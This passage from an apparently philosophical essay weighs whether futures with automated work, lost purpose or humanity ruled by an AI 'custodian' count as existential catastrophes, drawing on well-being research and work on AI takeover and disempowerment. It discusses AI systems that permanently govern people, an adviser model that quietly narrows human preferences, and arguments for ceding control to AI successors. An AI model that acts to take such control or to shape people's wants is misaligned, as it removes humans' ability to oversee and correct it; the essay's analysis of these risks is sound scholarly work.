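People would also need less practical help from each other. Parents cook for their children, drive them to school and sit up with them when they are ill. If machines did most of this, children would still need their parents' love, but parents would have fewer ordinary ways of showing it. Some parents would miss the chores, while others would be glad to have more energy for bedtime stories.

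### How much purpose comes from jobs

The argument assumes that people lose something when their work is no longer needed. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), by the economist Daniel Susskind, reviews the research and finds that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than most people suppose and varies between workers and over time. Susskind, quoted by Scripter, explains that people find meaning in jobs mainly because they spend most of their time there, so in a different society they might find it in whatever else they did. The anthropologist David Graeber used the phrase "bullshit jobs" for jobs that seem pointless even to the people who do them, like that of the consultant whose reports go unread.

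In an earlier paper, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), Danaher argued that people might be better off without jobs. According to Scripter, Danaher thinks that paid work tends to be bad for people because of features such as hierarchy and lack of autonomy, and that people could find excellence, community and status in voluntary activities instead. This view is compatible with his fears about moral patients, despite the apparent tension, because freedom from work would be good for people who had somewhere else to use that freedom.

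Scripter accepts that work and meaning need not go together, but he thinks optimists forget that the people losing their jobs would have built their identities around what they do, in societies that treat a job as the sign of a respectable adult. There may be other sources of meaning for a fifty-year-old engineer who loses a job, but they don't replace what the job provided. Scripter also cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who connect the rise in American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol with the loss of the working-class way of life that jobs had supported.

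His argument is mainly about a transitional period in which some people have lost their work and others still have it. He grants that the damage may not occur in a world where nobody has worked for a long time. He and Susskind therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they could both be right if losing one's work is terrible but never having had any is not.

### People without jobs today

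Unemployment is bad for most people's mental health. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, Paul and Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people with and without jobs at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. The average unemployed person was 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than the average person with a job, and more distressed than roughly 70 per cent of people with jobs. Psychological problems affected 34 per cent of the unemployed and 16 per cent of the employed.

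Some of this gap could exist because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, but Paul and Moser found only weak effects of this kind. Natural experiments, such as factory closures, and studies that followed people over time indicated that unemployment itself causes distress. Paul and Moser also found a larger effect among men, manual workers and people in countries with weak unemployment protection. Even so, about two thirds of the unemployed had no psychological problems by these measures.

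Losing a job takes away several things at once. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda helped to study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed around 1930. She later argued that a job provides more than money, including a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status and a part in some shared purpose. Only the last of these is close to what the argument about being needed is about. Some comparisons help to separate them:

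| | Income | Status | Routine | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | falls | falls | lost | lost |
| Retiring after unemployment | changes little | recovers | still missing | still missing |
| Winning a lottery | rises | changes little | mostly kept | mostly kept |
| Receiving a guaranteed income | rises | changes little | mostly kept | mostly kept |
| Getting a job instead of equal cash | the same | may rise | gained | gained |

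### Money

Lottery wins are a good test of how money affects well-being, because chance decides who gets it. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade with time. The difference was small, about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000 won, and the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller still.

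However, a related study of Swedish lotteries by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or roughly $1,100 after a win of $100,000. The lottery results show that unearned money doesn't ruin people's lives, but most of the winners of working age kept their jobs, so the results can't show how people fare without work.

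The same applies to the largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. In a companion study, the researchers found that stress fell considerably at first, but the improvement did not last.

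People in the trial knew that the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a job would have been risky. We therefore can't infer much from their behaviour about what they would do with a permanent income. But they didn't devote their extra hours to study or other productive projects, which is mild evidence against the idea that people with free time will find purpose without help.

An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh came closer to separating work from money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, the same amount of cash without work, or neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing, mainly among men, but cash alone did not. Two thirds of those with jobs were willing to work for no pay.

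This is the best evidence for the claim that people need to be needed. It shows that a job can be valuable for reasons other than income, but it doesn't show what those reasons are. People in the camps had very little else to do, so they may have valued the routine or the company more than the feeling of being useful. A wealthy society with no jobs could offer far more alternatives than a refugee camp does.

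### Status and routine

Status seems to explain much of what unemployed people suffer. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a long-running German survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Unemployed people became substantially more satisfied when they retired, while people who went straight from a job into retirement hardly changed in satisfaction.

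Someone who retires from unemployment still has no job, no colleagues and no employer who needs her, but nobody expects her to work any more. The researchers conclude that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social norm. Retirement also ends the search for work and makes the future more predictable, which may account for some of the improvement. But if the main problem were that nobody needed people's labour, retiring should not have helped.

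Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found a similar pattern in Britain. Unemployed people had better mental wellbeing if their partner was also unemployed or if they lived in a region with high unemployment. This would make sense if status is what matters, because being out of work is less shameful when many others are too. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) gives an anecdotal example of the same concern. An engineer's colleagues now ask why he doesn't give difficult problems to Claude, an AI model. He minds that they no longer treat him as an authority, not that Claude solves the problems.

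People in a society without jobs would still compete for status, for example as musicians, athletes or organisers of the village fête. It is unclear whether this would be an improvement. Many people get modest but secure respect from doing an ordinary job properly, whereas only a few can be admired as musicians.

People may need only a little work to get routine and company. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30 per cent on average, with no sign that longer hours brought a further benefit. Healthier people may be more likely to take such jobs, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, if one day's work a week provides most of the psychological benefit, Knell and Rüther's small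 jobs in care and teaching could help a lot, and so might a regular commitment to a choir or a sports club.

### Usefulness

That leaves usefulness, which is the hardest to isolate. Distress and life satisfaction are also poor measures of it, because a person can be cheerful without purpose or have a strong purpose that makes her miserable. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, by Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), measures purpose more directly. It uses data on 8,113 Americans and compares people around the ages when they become eligible for a state pension. This reduces the problem that people who already feel aimless may choose to retire early.

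Retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had retired from jobs they disliked. These people had done work that others were willing to pay for, so the argument from lost usefulness implies that they would feel less purposeful once they stopped. The argument might still hold for people who love their work, such as the surgeon, since the average for a whole population can rise even if one group's sense of purpose falls.

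### When nobody works

None of this research can show what would happen if useful work ended for everyone, because all of it took place in societies where most people still worked. Pensioners may enjoy their leisure because they feel they have earned it, which somebody who had never worked could not feel. Many still advise their working children or look after grandchildren while the parents are at work. Lottery winners could return to a job if they wanted one.

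The bias could run in either direction. If nobody had a job, being unemployed would carry no stigma, and people would have friends at home during the day. Schools could prepare children for this life from the start. But when a community's factory closes, people can hope that another employer will come, or at least that their children will move away and find work. If there were no jobs anywhere, they would lose that hope, along with the clubs and friendships that had formed around workplaces. The evidence from Marienthal and from Case and Deaton's work suggests that a community can deteriorate even when everyone in it has lost the same thing.

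As a rough guide to the transition, suppose that psychological problems became as common among people who now have jobs as they are among the unemployed today. The share affected would rise from 16 to 34 per cent, or by 18 people in every 100. This would be a public health disaster, but most people would be no more ill than before. The true figure could be lower if people kept their incomes and nobody blamed them for being out of work, or higher if whole towns declined at once. It could also miss people who might feel that their lives had become pointless without showing any symptoms, because it measures only distress.

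Much of that damage would probably fade over a generation or two. The German retirement results suggest that people recover when society stops expecting them to work, and the American ones suggest that purpose doesn't depend on a job for most people who give one up. People born after the change would not have to replace an identity built around work. Some of them would still want to cure diseases or feed the hungry, and would find that machines had already done it. Their loss could be permanent, and nobody knows how many such people there would be or how easily they would come to want other things. Present evidence therefore makes it plausible that many people would lose their purpose for years or decades and that a minority would never regain or find one, but not that nearly everyone would be without purpose for ever, as in World B. It tells us almost nothing about deep redundancy, because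 nobody has lived in a world where even activities like practising the piano were pointless.

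## Whether losing control matters if people live well

People in World C have the purpose that people in World B lack. One of them, Ines, restores wooden boats, teaches her nephew to sail and plays the accordion at friends' weddings. She is healthy, chooses how to spend her days and would say that her life is going well. But AI systems decide how her country uses its land, what its laboratories study and what its army does, and none of this would change even if everyone wanted it to.

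In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two losses. "Incapacitation" is losing the power to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Ines has suffered only disenfranchisement. Bales mostly leaves open how bad this would be, but notes that it matters whether a cruel dictator or a democratic public loses control.

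Collective agency might be valuable as a means, because people who can steer their institutions can correct mistakes, protect their welfare and aim for a better future. Or it might have final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Ines's world would then lack something important even if control would never improve anyone's life. A good enough machine could provide every benefit people would use control to get, but people governed by it wouldn't be governing themselves.

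### A custodian that never fails

Suppose that one AI system, the custodian, runs Ines's society entirely for the benefit of its people. It knows better than they do what would make their lives go well, and it will never make a mistake or change for the worse. Collective agency is then useless as a means to good lives. If people took back control, they would build some reservoirs in the wrong places and sometimes start wars.

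In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a similar case in which an AGI, acting in humanity's interests, places the whole species under a conservatorship, as a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. People could either decide for themselves and get worse results, or submit. Krook believes that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. Someone who values control only as a means has to disagree and say that submitting would be the right choice.

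Many people find the custodian repellent, perhaps because they value self-government for its own sake. But they may also be unable to believe in a ruler that never fails, since history has no examples of one. Nobody could confirm in advance that a system would stay perfect for a million years, so people would want to check it from time to time and replace it if necessary. The ability to do that is a form of collective agency.

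### A custodian that drifts

Let a year under a new custodian be worth 100, and a year of self-government 80, because people make mistakes. Now suppose that the custodian's idea of what is good for people gets slightly worse, so that each year is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before. After *t* years, a year under the custodian is worth

$$100\times 0.999^{t}$$

People are better off than they would be under self-government for the first 223 years. After a thousand years, their lives are worth 37, and after ten thousand almost nothing. If they have kept the power to install a fresh custodian whenever the old one falls to 80, they do much better:

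| Arrangement | Average value of a year over a million years |
|---|---|
| A perfect custodian | 100 |
| A drifting custodian that people can replace | about 90 |
| Self-government | 80 |
| A drifting custodian that people can't replace | 0.1 |

An irreplaceable custodian would match self-government over a million years only if its annual loss were below about one part in two million. Being able to replace the custodian is therefore worth far more than being able to make everyday decisions. Ines's society could delegate nearly everything and be better off, as long as it could change the arrangement.

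These figures assume that drift always makes things worse, which is a simplification, though most random changes to something that works well do damage it. They also assume that self-governing people survive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the public debate on AI risk, identifies five speakers who argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If self-governing people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying themselves each year, their average over a million years would be 0.08, slightly worse than under the irreplaceable custodian. The case for control as a means therefore depends on how dangerous people are to themselves. A replaceable custodian would still do better if it could keep people from destroying themselves while leaving them able to dismiss it.

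A custodian can also become a bad ruler without changing. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, points out that locking in a machine's motives increases the risk that its idea of our interests will diverge from our own. If Europeans had built a custodian in 1750 and taught it the accepted morality of the time, it might still be returning runaway slaves to their owners, and people who had since turned against slavery would be unable to stop it. A fixed custodian would protect people if their morals got worse, but it would be worth having only if they had little left to learn about morality.

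### Why people might not notice

The power to replace a custodian helps only people who notice that it has drifted and still want something different. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI systems could undermine both conditions just by trying to do what people want. Such a system looks for recommendations that people will approve of, but people's intentions respond to their surroundings, which increasingly include those recommendations. Since people with simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, a system that is good at winning approval may gradually simplify what they want, even without seeking power or deceiving anyone.

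People might lose control without feeling it. Mitelut and colleagues review research on the sense of agency, the feeling of being the cause of one's own thoughts and actions, and conclude that people can feel in control without being in control.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulation. A person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding on average, while random influences raise or lower the value she places on each. Without an AI adviser, she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an adviser that knows what she values, tells the truth and has no aims of its own, but slightly raises the value she places on whatever it recommends. Each nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet she ends up choosing only one option.

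Small nudges matter because they all push in the same direction. Random pushes largely cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value only about 100 times as far as a single push. In the same period, 10,000 nudges in one direction, each 1/200 the size of a random push, move it 50 times as far as a single random push. Restricting the adviser to the person's original values reduces the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the adviser can shift any value works better.

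This is a toy model, and it assumes the feedback that drives the result. The simulated person never gets bored or asks a friend for a second opinion. She also collects more reward with the adviser than without it, so not everyone would agree that she has lost anything.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect agency as a separate goal. They measure a person's agency by adding up the goals open to her, each valued by how much it would contribute to her life and whether she could achieve it:

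$$F_t=\sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

The proposed system multiplies the new value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty weight, which is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the loss of others. As written, the penalty fails when a goal disappears completely. Suppose someone's goals are worth 5, 3 and 2, and a recommendation would change them to 12, 0 and 0. The total rises from 10 to 12 whatever the weight, because any weight times zero is zero. Subtracting the losses instead would give 12 − 5 = 7, which is below the original 10, so the system would reject the recommendation.

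As a practical substitute for this calculation, they suggest checking recommendations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration includes a right to take part in government, so World C would fail the check no matter how content its people were.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used a well-known thought experiment to test whether anything matters to us except how our lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them.

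Some of the reluctance may be a preference for the life people already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the real life awaiting them, only about half chose to leave.

Ines's boats float and her friends exist, so World C is not an experience machine. A closer test would be a country where the custodian stages elections. Citizens campaign, argue and celebrate their victories, but the custodian then does what it had always intended to do. In a neighboring country, people live equally well and their votes count. Someone who would rather live in the second country cares about more than the feeling of governing.

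You may be objecting only to the fraud, though. If the custodian announced that all votes were advisory, nobody would be deceived, and the only remaining difference between the countries would be collective agency. Many people would probably still prefer the second country, but less strongly than they would refuse Nozick's machine, which would also separate them from their friends.

### Well-kept animals

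Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as looking forward to this. Sparrow argues that even the kindest owner would leave us unfree. He uses republicanism, a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has developed.

On the more common view, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, so Ines is free. Republicans say she is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, which means without having to answer to her interests and opinions. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that, on this view, people can be unfree without any interference and free despite some. For example, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, while a citizen who has to pay a tax may be free if she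 and others can effectively contest it.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under a machine that was certain never to want to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People would keep their freedom only if the machine were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could constrain a superintelligence in this way.

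Luck replies that a perfectly good God would have at least as much power over us, and nobody could take that power away. So if Sparrow's argument works, we should hope that God does not exist. Luck also points out that you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. Similarly, a machine might be incapable of wanting to harm people and still be intelligent.

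Some republicans will accept the conclusion about God. But many people would be delighted to learn that a perfectly good being was looking after them, which suggests that they see domination by such a being as a minor drawback. That isn't evidence that they would feel the same about a machine whose goodness they had to take on trust.

The comparison with pets also gets some of its force from treatment that World C excludes. Owners decide whether their dogs may breed and when to put them down, while Ines runs her own life. In another respect, she is worse off than a dog, which doesn't miss out on politics because it can't form political aims. If Ines thinks her country should tear down its dams, she has no way to pursue that aim, even with everyone's support.

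Republicans might also struggle to say who dominates Ines. In gradual disempowerment, thousands of firms and governments may be reacting to one another, with nobody able to interfere with her at will. She would have as little say as under a custodian, so whatever is wrong with her position can't only be that somebody dominates her.

### What makes a life go well

Whether Ines herself is worse off depends on what well-being consists of. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory.

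| Theory | What makes a life go well | What World C takes away | What the experience machine takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Nothing | Nothing |
| Preference theories | Getting what one wants | Self-government, if people want it | Whatever people want really to happen |
| Objective-list theories | Goods such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not people want them | Self-government, if it is on the list | Real friendships and achievements |

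Hedonists would value control only as a means to happiness, so they have no complaint about World C as long as people stay happy. For preference theorists, Ines is worse off if she longs for her country to govern itself, even if she enjoys every day, but she seems to lose nothing if she has never thought about it.

But it may matter why she has never thought about it. If a system spent twenty years steering her towards boats and away from politics because boats were easier to provide, her contentment is poor evidence that nothing is missing. Some preference theorists therefore count only what people would want if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be our willing servants would violate their autonomy. If the servants' willingness doesn't excuse the designer, it is hard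 to see why it would when the servants are human.

Krook cites the claim by American slave owners that their slaves were happy, and answers it by quoting Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Douglass's testimony refutes the slave owners, but it doesn't show that nobody could be both powerless and happy. The example also shows little about World C because slaves, unlike people there, had no control over their private lives. People in the future Krook describes have less control than those in World C, since his AGI decides what they eat and whom they date.

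Objective-list theories most readily allow that losing control makes a life worse. In the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which Mitelut and colleagues draw on, a good life requires real opportunities as well as enjoyable results, and Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes taking part effectively in political choices. Even so, self-government is one item among many. If a life had five goods of equal weight, losing one completely would remove a fifth of its value. The loss would be much greater if the other goods were worthless without self-government, but Ines's friendships seem to keep their value even when parliament no longer matters.

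Some of the loss may not be a loss to any individual. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Derek Parfit's description of people who think progress in science, the arts and justice matters most. World C could have marvellous science and art, and a custodian might make its laws just. But people would have been given a just society instead of creating one, which would disappoint anyone who hoped humanity would work out for itself how to live.

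### What self-rule adds

Individual autonomy explains little of why collective agency is valuable. Ines has far more control over her boats than over elections. One vote rarely decides anything, so she loses very little personal control when elections stop mattering.

Some defenders of democracy, such as Niko Kolodny, value it because nobody in a democracy is another person's inferior. That is a serious reason to object to a World C in which a few hundred shareholders command the machines. The objection is much weaker if a custodian rules everybody alike, because people would still be one another's equals.

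One can also think of self-government as something people do together. An audience wouldn't notice if one singer in a choir of eighty fell silent, but each singer helps perform the Requiem and the audience only hears it. Replacing the choir with a flawless recording would give listeners better music, but the singers would no longer be making it together. On this view, Ines has lost her part in a joint achievement, and a custodian can't give it back by governing well. The loss is real for people who care about such projects, but it isn't obvious that it would be grave for people who prefer boats to self-government.

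### People who never had a say

Medieval peasants, most women before the twentieth century and the subjects of colonial empires had almost no say over how their societies ran. Many of them still had lives worth living, so a lack of political influence doesn't by itself ruin a life. *What kind of AI god should we create*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that many cultures have been comfortable leaving decisions to a central authority in exchange for stability.

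The history shows that people can live without collective agency, but not that it is worthless. Most of them also lived without anaesthetics, which are still valuable. Powerless individuals also belonged to a species that was collectively shaping its future. Peasants changed languages, religions and farming methods, and their rulers were mortal human beings who depended on other people. The peasants' descendants could also gain the say that they themselves never had, whereas nobody's descendants would gain one in a permanent World C.

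The objection works better against extreme claims. Anyone who says that Ines's life has lost nearly all its value has to say the same about most people who have ever lived, or explain why her life is so much worse than theirs.

### Choosing to delegate

Giving up control can also be an exercise of agency. Voters let independent central banks set interest rates, and passengers let pilots decide how to land the plane. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how her players train and what positions they play. She has power over them, but they have agreed to it because they want to improve, and it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. Ines's grandparents might have voted to appoint the custodian after a long public debate.

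It matters whether people who vote for the custodian could later change their minds, as the players can by leaving the team. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A permanent vote for the custodian would have the same problem, and it would also bind people like Ines, who weren't alive to vote.

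Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that giving up capacities for a safer and more predictable life is a natural part of evolution, as when single cells became parts of larger organisms. They reply that someone would have to decide for everyone whether the trade was acceptable. They also doubt that delegating nearly all agency could ever be completely safe, even if the AI systems protected people's agency at the time. Neither reply counts against a delegation that people understand, have voted for and can withdraw. But those people would still have collective agency, so they would not be living in World C.

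### Successors with lives of their own

Some writers think that human control matters less than who or what comes after us. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns discusses, goes further and argues that if AI systems would live much better lives than people, we should bring about our own extinction to free up resources for them. Greaves uses "humanity" in a broad sense that already includes sentient successors, and points out that even machines without feelings could replace us without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as they created large numbers of other beings who lived well.

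In World C, people survive, so the trade would be milder than Shiller's. Suppose ten billion people have lives worth 10 each, and losing self-government lowers this to 8. The total loss is 20 billion. If the same change allows a trillion AI systems to have lives worth 10 each, they add 10 trillion, 500 times the loss. Anyone who judges the future by its total well-being would prefer World C with these successors to World A without them.

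The calculation is useless if the machines feel nothing, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether they do. Finneron-Burns would reject it even if the machines did have feelings. She argues that humanity consists of human beings with reason, culture and flourishing, and that what happens to humanity matters to us even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. She thinks humanity would end if people became so dependent on technology that they lost their intelligence. But Ines and her friends can still think, make music and flourish, so World C isn't clearly bad by her definition.

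Recent work examines how much control people could keep over such successors. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) compare a developing AGI to a child and suggest reducing human control over it gradually, as good parents do. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from a version of Aristotle's ethics in which highly intelligent beings flourish only if they can choose their own complex projects and resist arbitrary interference. Training a machine to be inherently subordinate would then damage its chance of a good life, while leaving it independent could endanger humanity.

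If that is true of intelligent machines, it is presumably true of people too. A custodian that managed humanity for ever would deny people as a group the independence that its supporters want for AI systems. Individuals might still flourish, as Ines seems to by choosing her own projects. But anyone who hands over civilisation so that machines can direct their own future needs to explain why people shouldn't have the same freedom.

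Successors could also live well without having all the power. Immigrants can become citizens and vote without anyone else losing the right to do so. But if there were a hundred AI citizens for every human and each had an equal vote, humans would have about 1 per cent of the votes. They would need guaranteed powers over their own affairs, as a small nation might have in a large federation, and some way to make the majority respect those powers.

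## Which definitions the case meets, and whether the label is justified

Ines has lost very little or a great deal, depending on how much self-government is worth. Whether World C is an existential catastrophe depends mostly on the same judgment. The other worlds are easier to classify. In the table, each world lasts forever, and the machines have no lives of their own that could make up for what people lose. The α columns apply Greaves's test, with extinction as the benchmark.

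| World | Extinction only | Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) | α = 50% | α = 90% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no | People lose nothing except useful work |
| B | no | perhaps | perhaps | unlikely | It depends on how much of life's value comes from purpose, and on whether people could recover it |
| C | no | perhaps | perhaps | unlikely | It depends on how much self-government is worth |
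| D | no | yes | yes | probably | Most people live badly and can't change that |

Useful work may matter for its own sake, but that would change the verdict on World A only if such work made up more than half of the future's value, which is hard to believe when people live as well as the retired bus driver. World A doesn't meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard either, because its people can still revise what AI systems do.

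Moving into World A could still be an existential catastrophe, because expected value depends on what is likely to happen next. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the future has an expected value of 100 before useful work ends. Suppose also that the end of useful work leads either to a future worth 100 or to a permanent World D worth 5. The change then destroys more than half of the expected value if the probability of World D is above about 53 per cent. The evidence from oil states falls far short of establishing such a probability for established democracies. But someone who accepted it could consistently call the end of useful work an existential catastrophe and still think World A would be a good place to live.

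Whether World B meets a definition depends first on how deep the loss is. If a fifth of the population never found a purpose, and their lives were worth half as much as a result, the future would lose 10 of its 100 points. The loss would reach the looser threshold only if nearly everyone lost their purpose, and with it more than half of what makes their lives worth living. Present evidence doesn't suggest a loss on that scale.

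Even if it happened, the people of World B would still govern themselves, so they could experiment with their schools, customs and technology until they found something worth doing. If a future without purpose is worth 40 out of 100, a one in four chance of full recovery raises its expected value to 55, and the loss no longer qualifies. It would qualify only if the chance of recovery were below one in six.

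A permanent World D is an existential catastrophe on every definition except the narrowest. Suppose each life there is worth a fifth of what it would have been, and the automated economy leaves room for only a quarter as many people. The future is then worth 5, which qualifies at either α. If the population stayed the same size, the future would be worth 20 and World D would qualify only at the looser α.

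### World C in numbers

Judged on welfare alone, World C might be worth 90, since people live well but can't correct the system's occasional mistakes. That loss of 10 points meets neither of Greaves's thresholds. Someone who also values self-government for its own sake might put World C at 40, a loss of 60 points, which qualifies if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent.

A fall from 90 to 40 requires self-government to make up about 56 per cent of the future's value. The table shows what other shares would imply.

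| Self-government's share of the future's value | Value of World C | α = 50% | α = 90% | Largest extinction risk worth taking to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | no | no | 10% |
| 20% | 72 | no | no | 28% |
| 56% | 40 | yes | no | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | yes | yes | 91% |

World C passes the looser test only if the share is above about 44 per cent, and the stricter test only if it is above about 89 per cent. Treating self-government as one important good among five is therefore not enough to pass either test.

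The last column expresses each value as a choice. Suppose people could escape World C only by a gamble that restores their old prospects if it succeeds and painlessly ends humanity if it fails. Anyone who values World C at 40 should accept the gamble if the risk of extinction is below 60 per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, tests intuitions with a similar gamble, starting from a future in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy. It suggests that, by common sense, no better future would justify risking this one on a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction.

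Ines's world is less attractive than that, but many people who dislike it would probably still refuse to toss a coin between extinction and getting control back. If so, they seem to value World C at more than 50, and by Greaves's test they shouldn't call it an existential catastrophe. Their refusal isn't conclusive, though, because they may be thinking of their own children's deaths or may simply dislike large risks.

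World C could also qualify for a reason that has little to do with self-government. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost everything to building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to people. They call this "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life falls. Suppose humanity would otherwise have grown to a hundred times its present size, with everyone living well, but World C keeps the population where it is. Measured by total welfare, World C is then worth about 1 and passes both tests, although Ines and her friends are as happy as ever.

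This argument persuades only those who think that adding happy people makes the future better. It also applies to a self-governing population that chose to stay small. Losing control matters here because people could no longer decide to increase their numbers. The value of 90 therefore assumes that World C has about as many people as there would otherwise have been.

### Bostrom's and Ord's classes

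World A belongs to none of the classes. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme, Worlds B, C and D would be flawed realisations if civilisation had reached technological maturity and the flaw was bad enough. World C would be subsequent ruination if people lived in World A for some centuries after reaching maturity and then lost control, or permanent stagnation if whoever ran the world stopped technology from advancing further. In his 2002 scheme, a gradual drift into B, C or D would be a whimper, whereas a small group that used machines to impose its values on everyone would cause a shriek.

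In Ord's scheme, World D and the worst versions of Worlds B and C are unrecoverable dystopias. World D would be an undesired dystopia if competition had produced it, and an enforced one if the owners of the machines wanted it. World C might be a desired dystopia, because people like Ines may be content without knowing what they have given up. However, Ord reserves the term "dystopia" for worlds "with little or no value", which rules out a World C worth 40 or 90. These classes are useful for describing how a future went wrong, but they can't settle whether it is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

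### Losses that people survive

The best reason to use the label is that people who think only about extinction ignore permanent losses that humanity would survive. For example, an official who tracked only the probability of extinction would be indifferent between World A and World D.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, makes a more general argument of this kind. He distinguishes Surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction, from Flourishing, which means improving the future if we avoid them. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future if it survives will be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future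 as good as possible would instead raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 percentage points, or 36 times as much.

These figures are illustrative, but MacAskill describes them as close to his own views. He thinks people neglect Flourishing partly because its failures are subtle. A future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible, and few people would campaign against it. He isn't confident that Flourishing deserves higher priority than Surviving, mainly because he is unsure whether anyone can do much about such failures.

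World C is a good example of a subtle failure because its people are comfortable and may not know that anything is missing. But MacAskill's argument supports paying attention to World C more than it supports the label. He lists permanent disempowerment beside extinction as a failure to survive. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which introduces his essays, says that altruists who care about the future tend to work on survival, or on preventing valueless AI systems from permanently disempowering people. The neglected losses he has in mind are therefore mostly of other kinds.

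MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025) describes a failure to survive as a near-total loss of value. A World C worth 1 or 9 fits that description, but one worth 40 or 90 is a failure of Flourishing, which he would advise taking seriously without calling it an existential catastrophe.

His figures also show why the label should depend on a comparison with a realistic future. An 80 per cent chance of a future that is 10 per cent as good as possible has an expected value of 8 per cent of the best one. If any future that fell far short of the best counted as an existential catastrophe, the future he expects would count even if no one lost their job. Greaves's test avoids this by comparing World C with the future people could have expected, which may itself be disappointing.

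### What the label does to priorities

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating this as the only priority. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 per cent worse for ever. The paper divides the effect of such a decision into two parts:

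$$\Delta \mathrm{EV} = (P_x-P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x-K_b)$$

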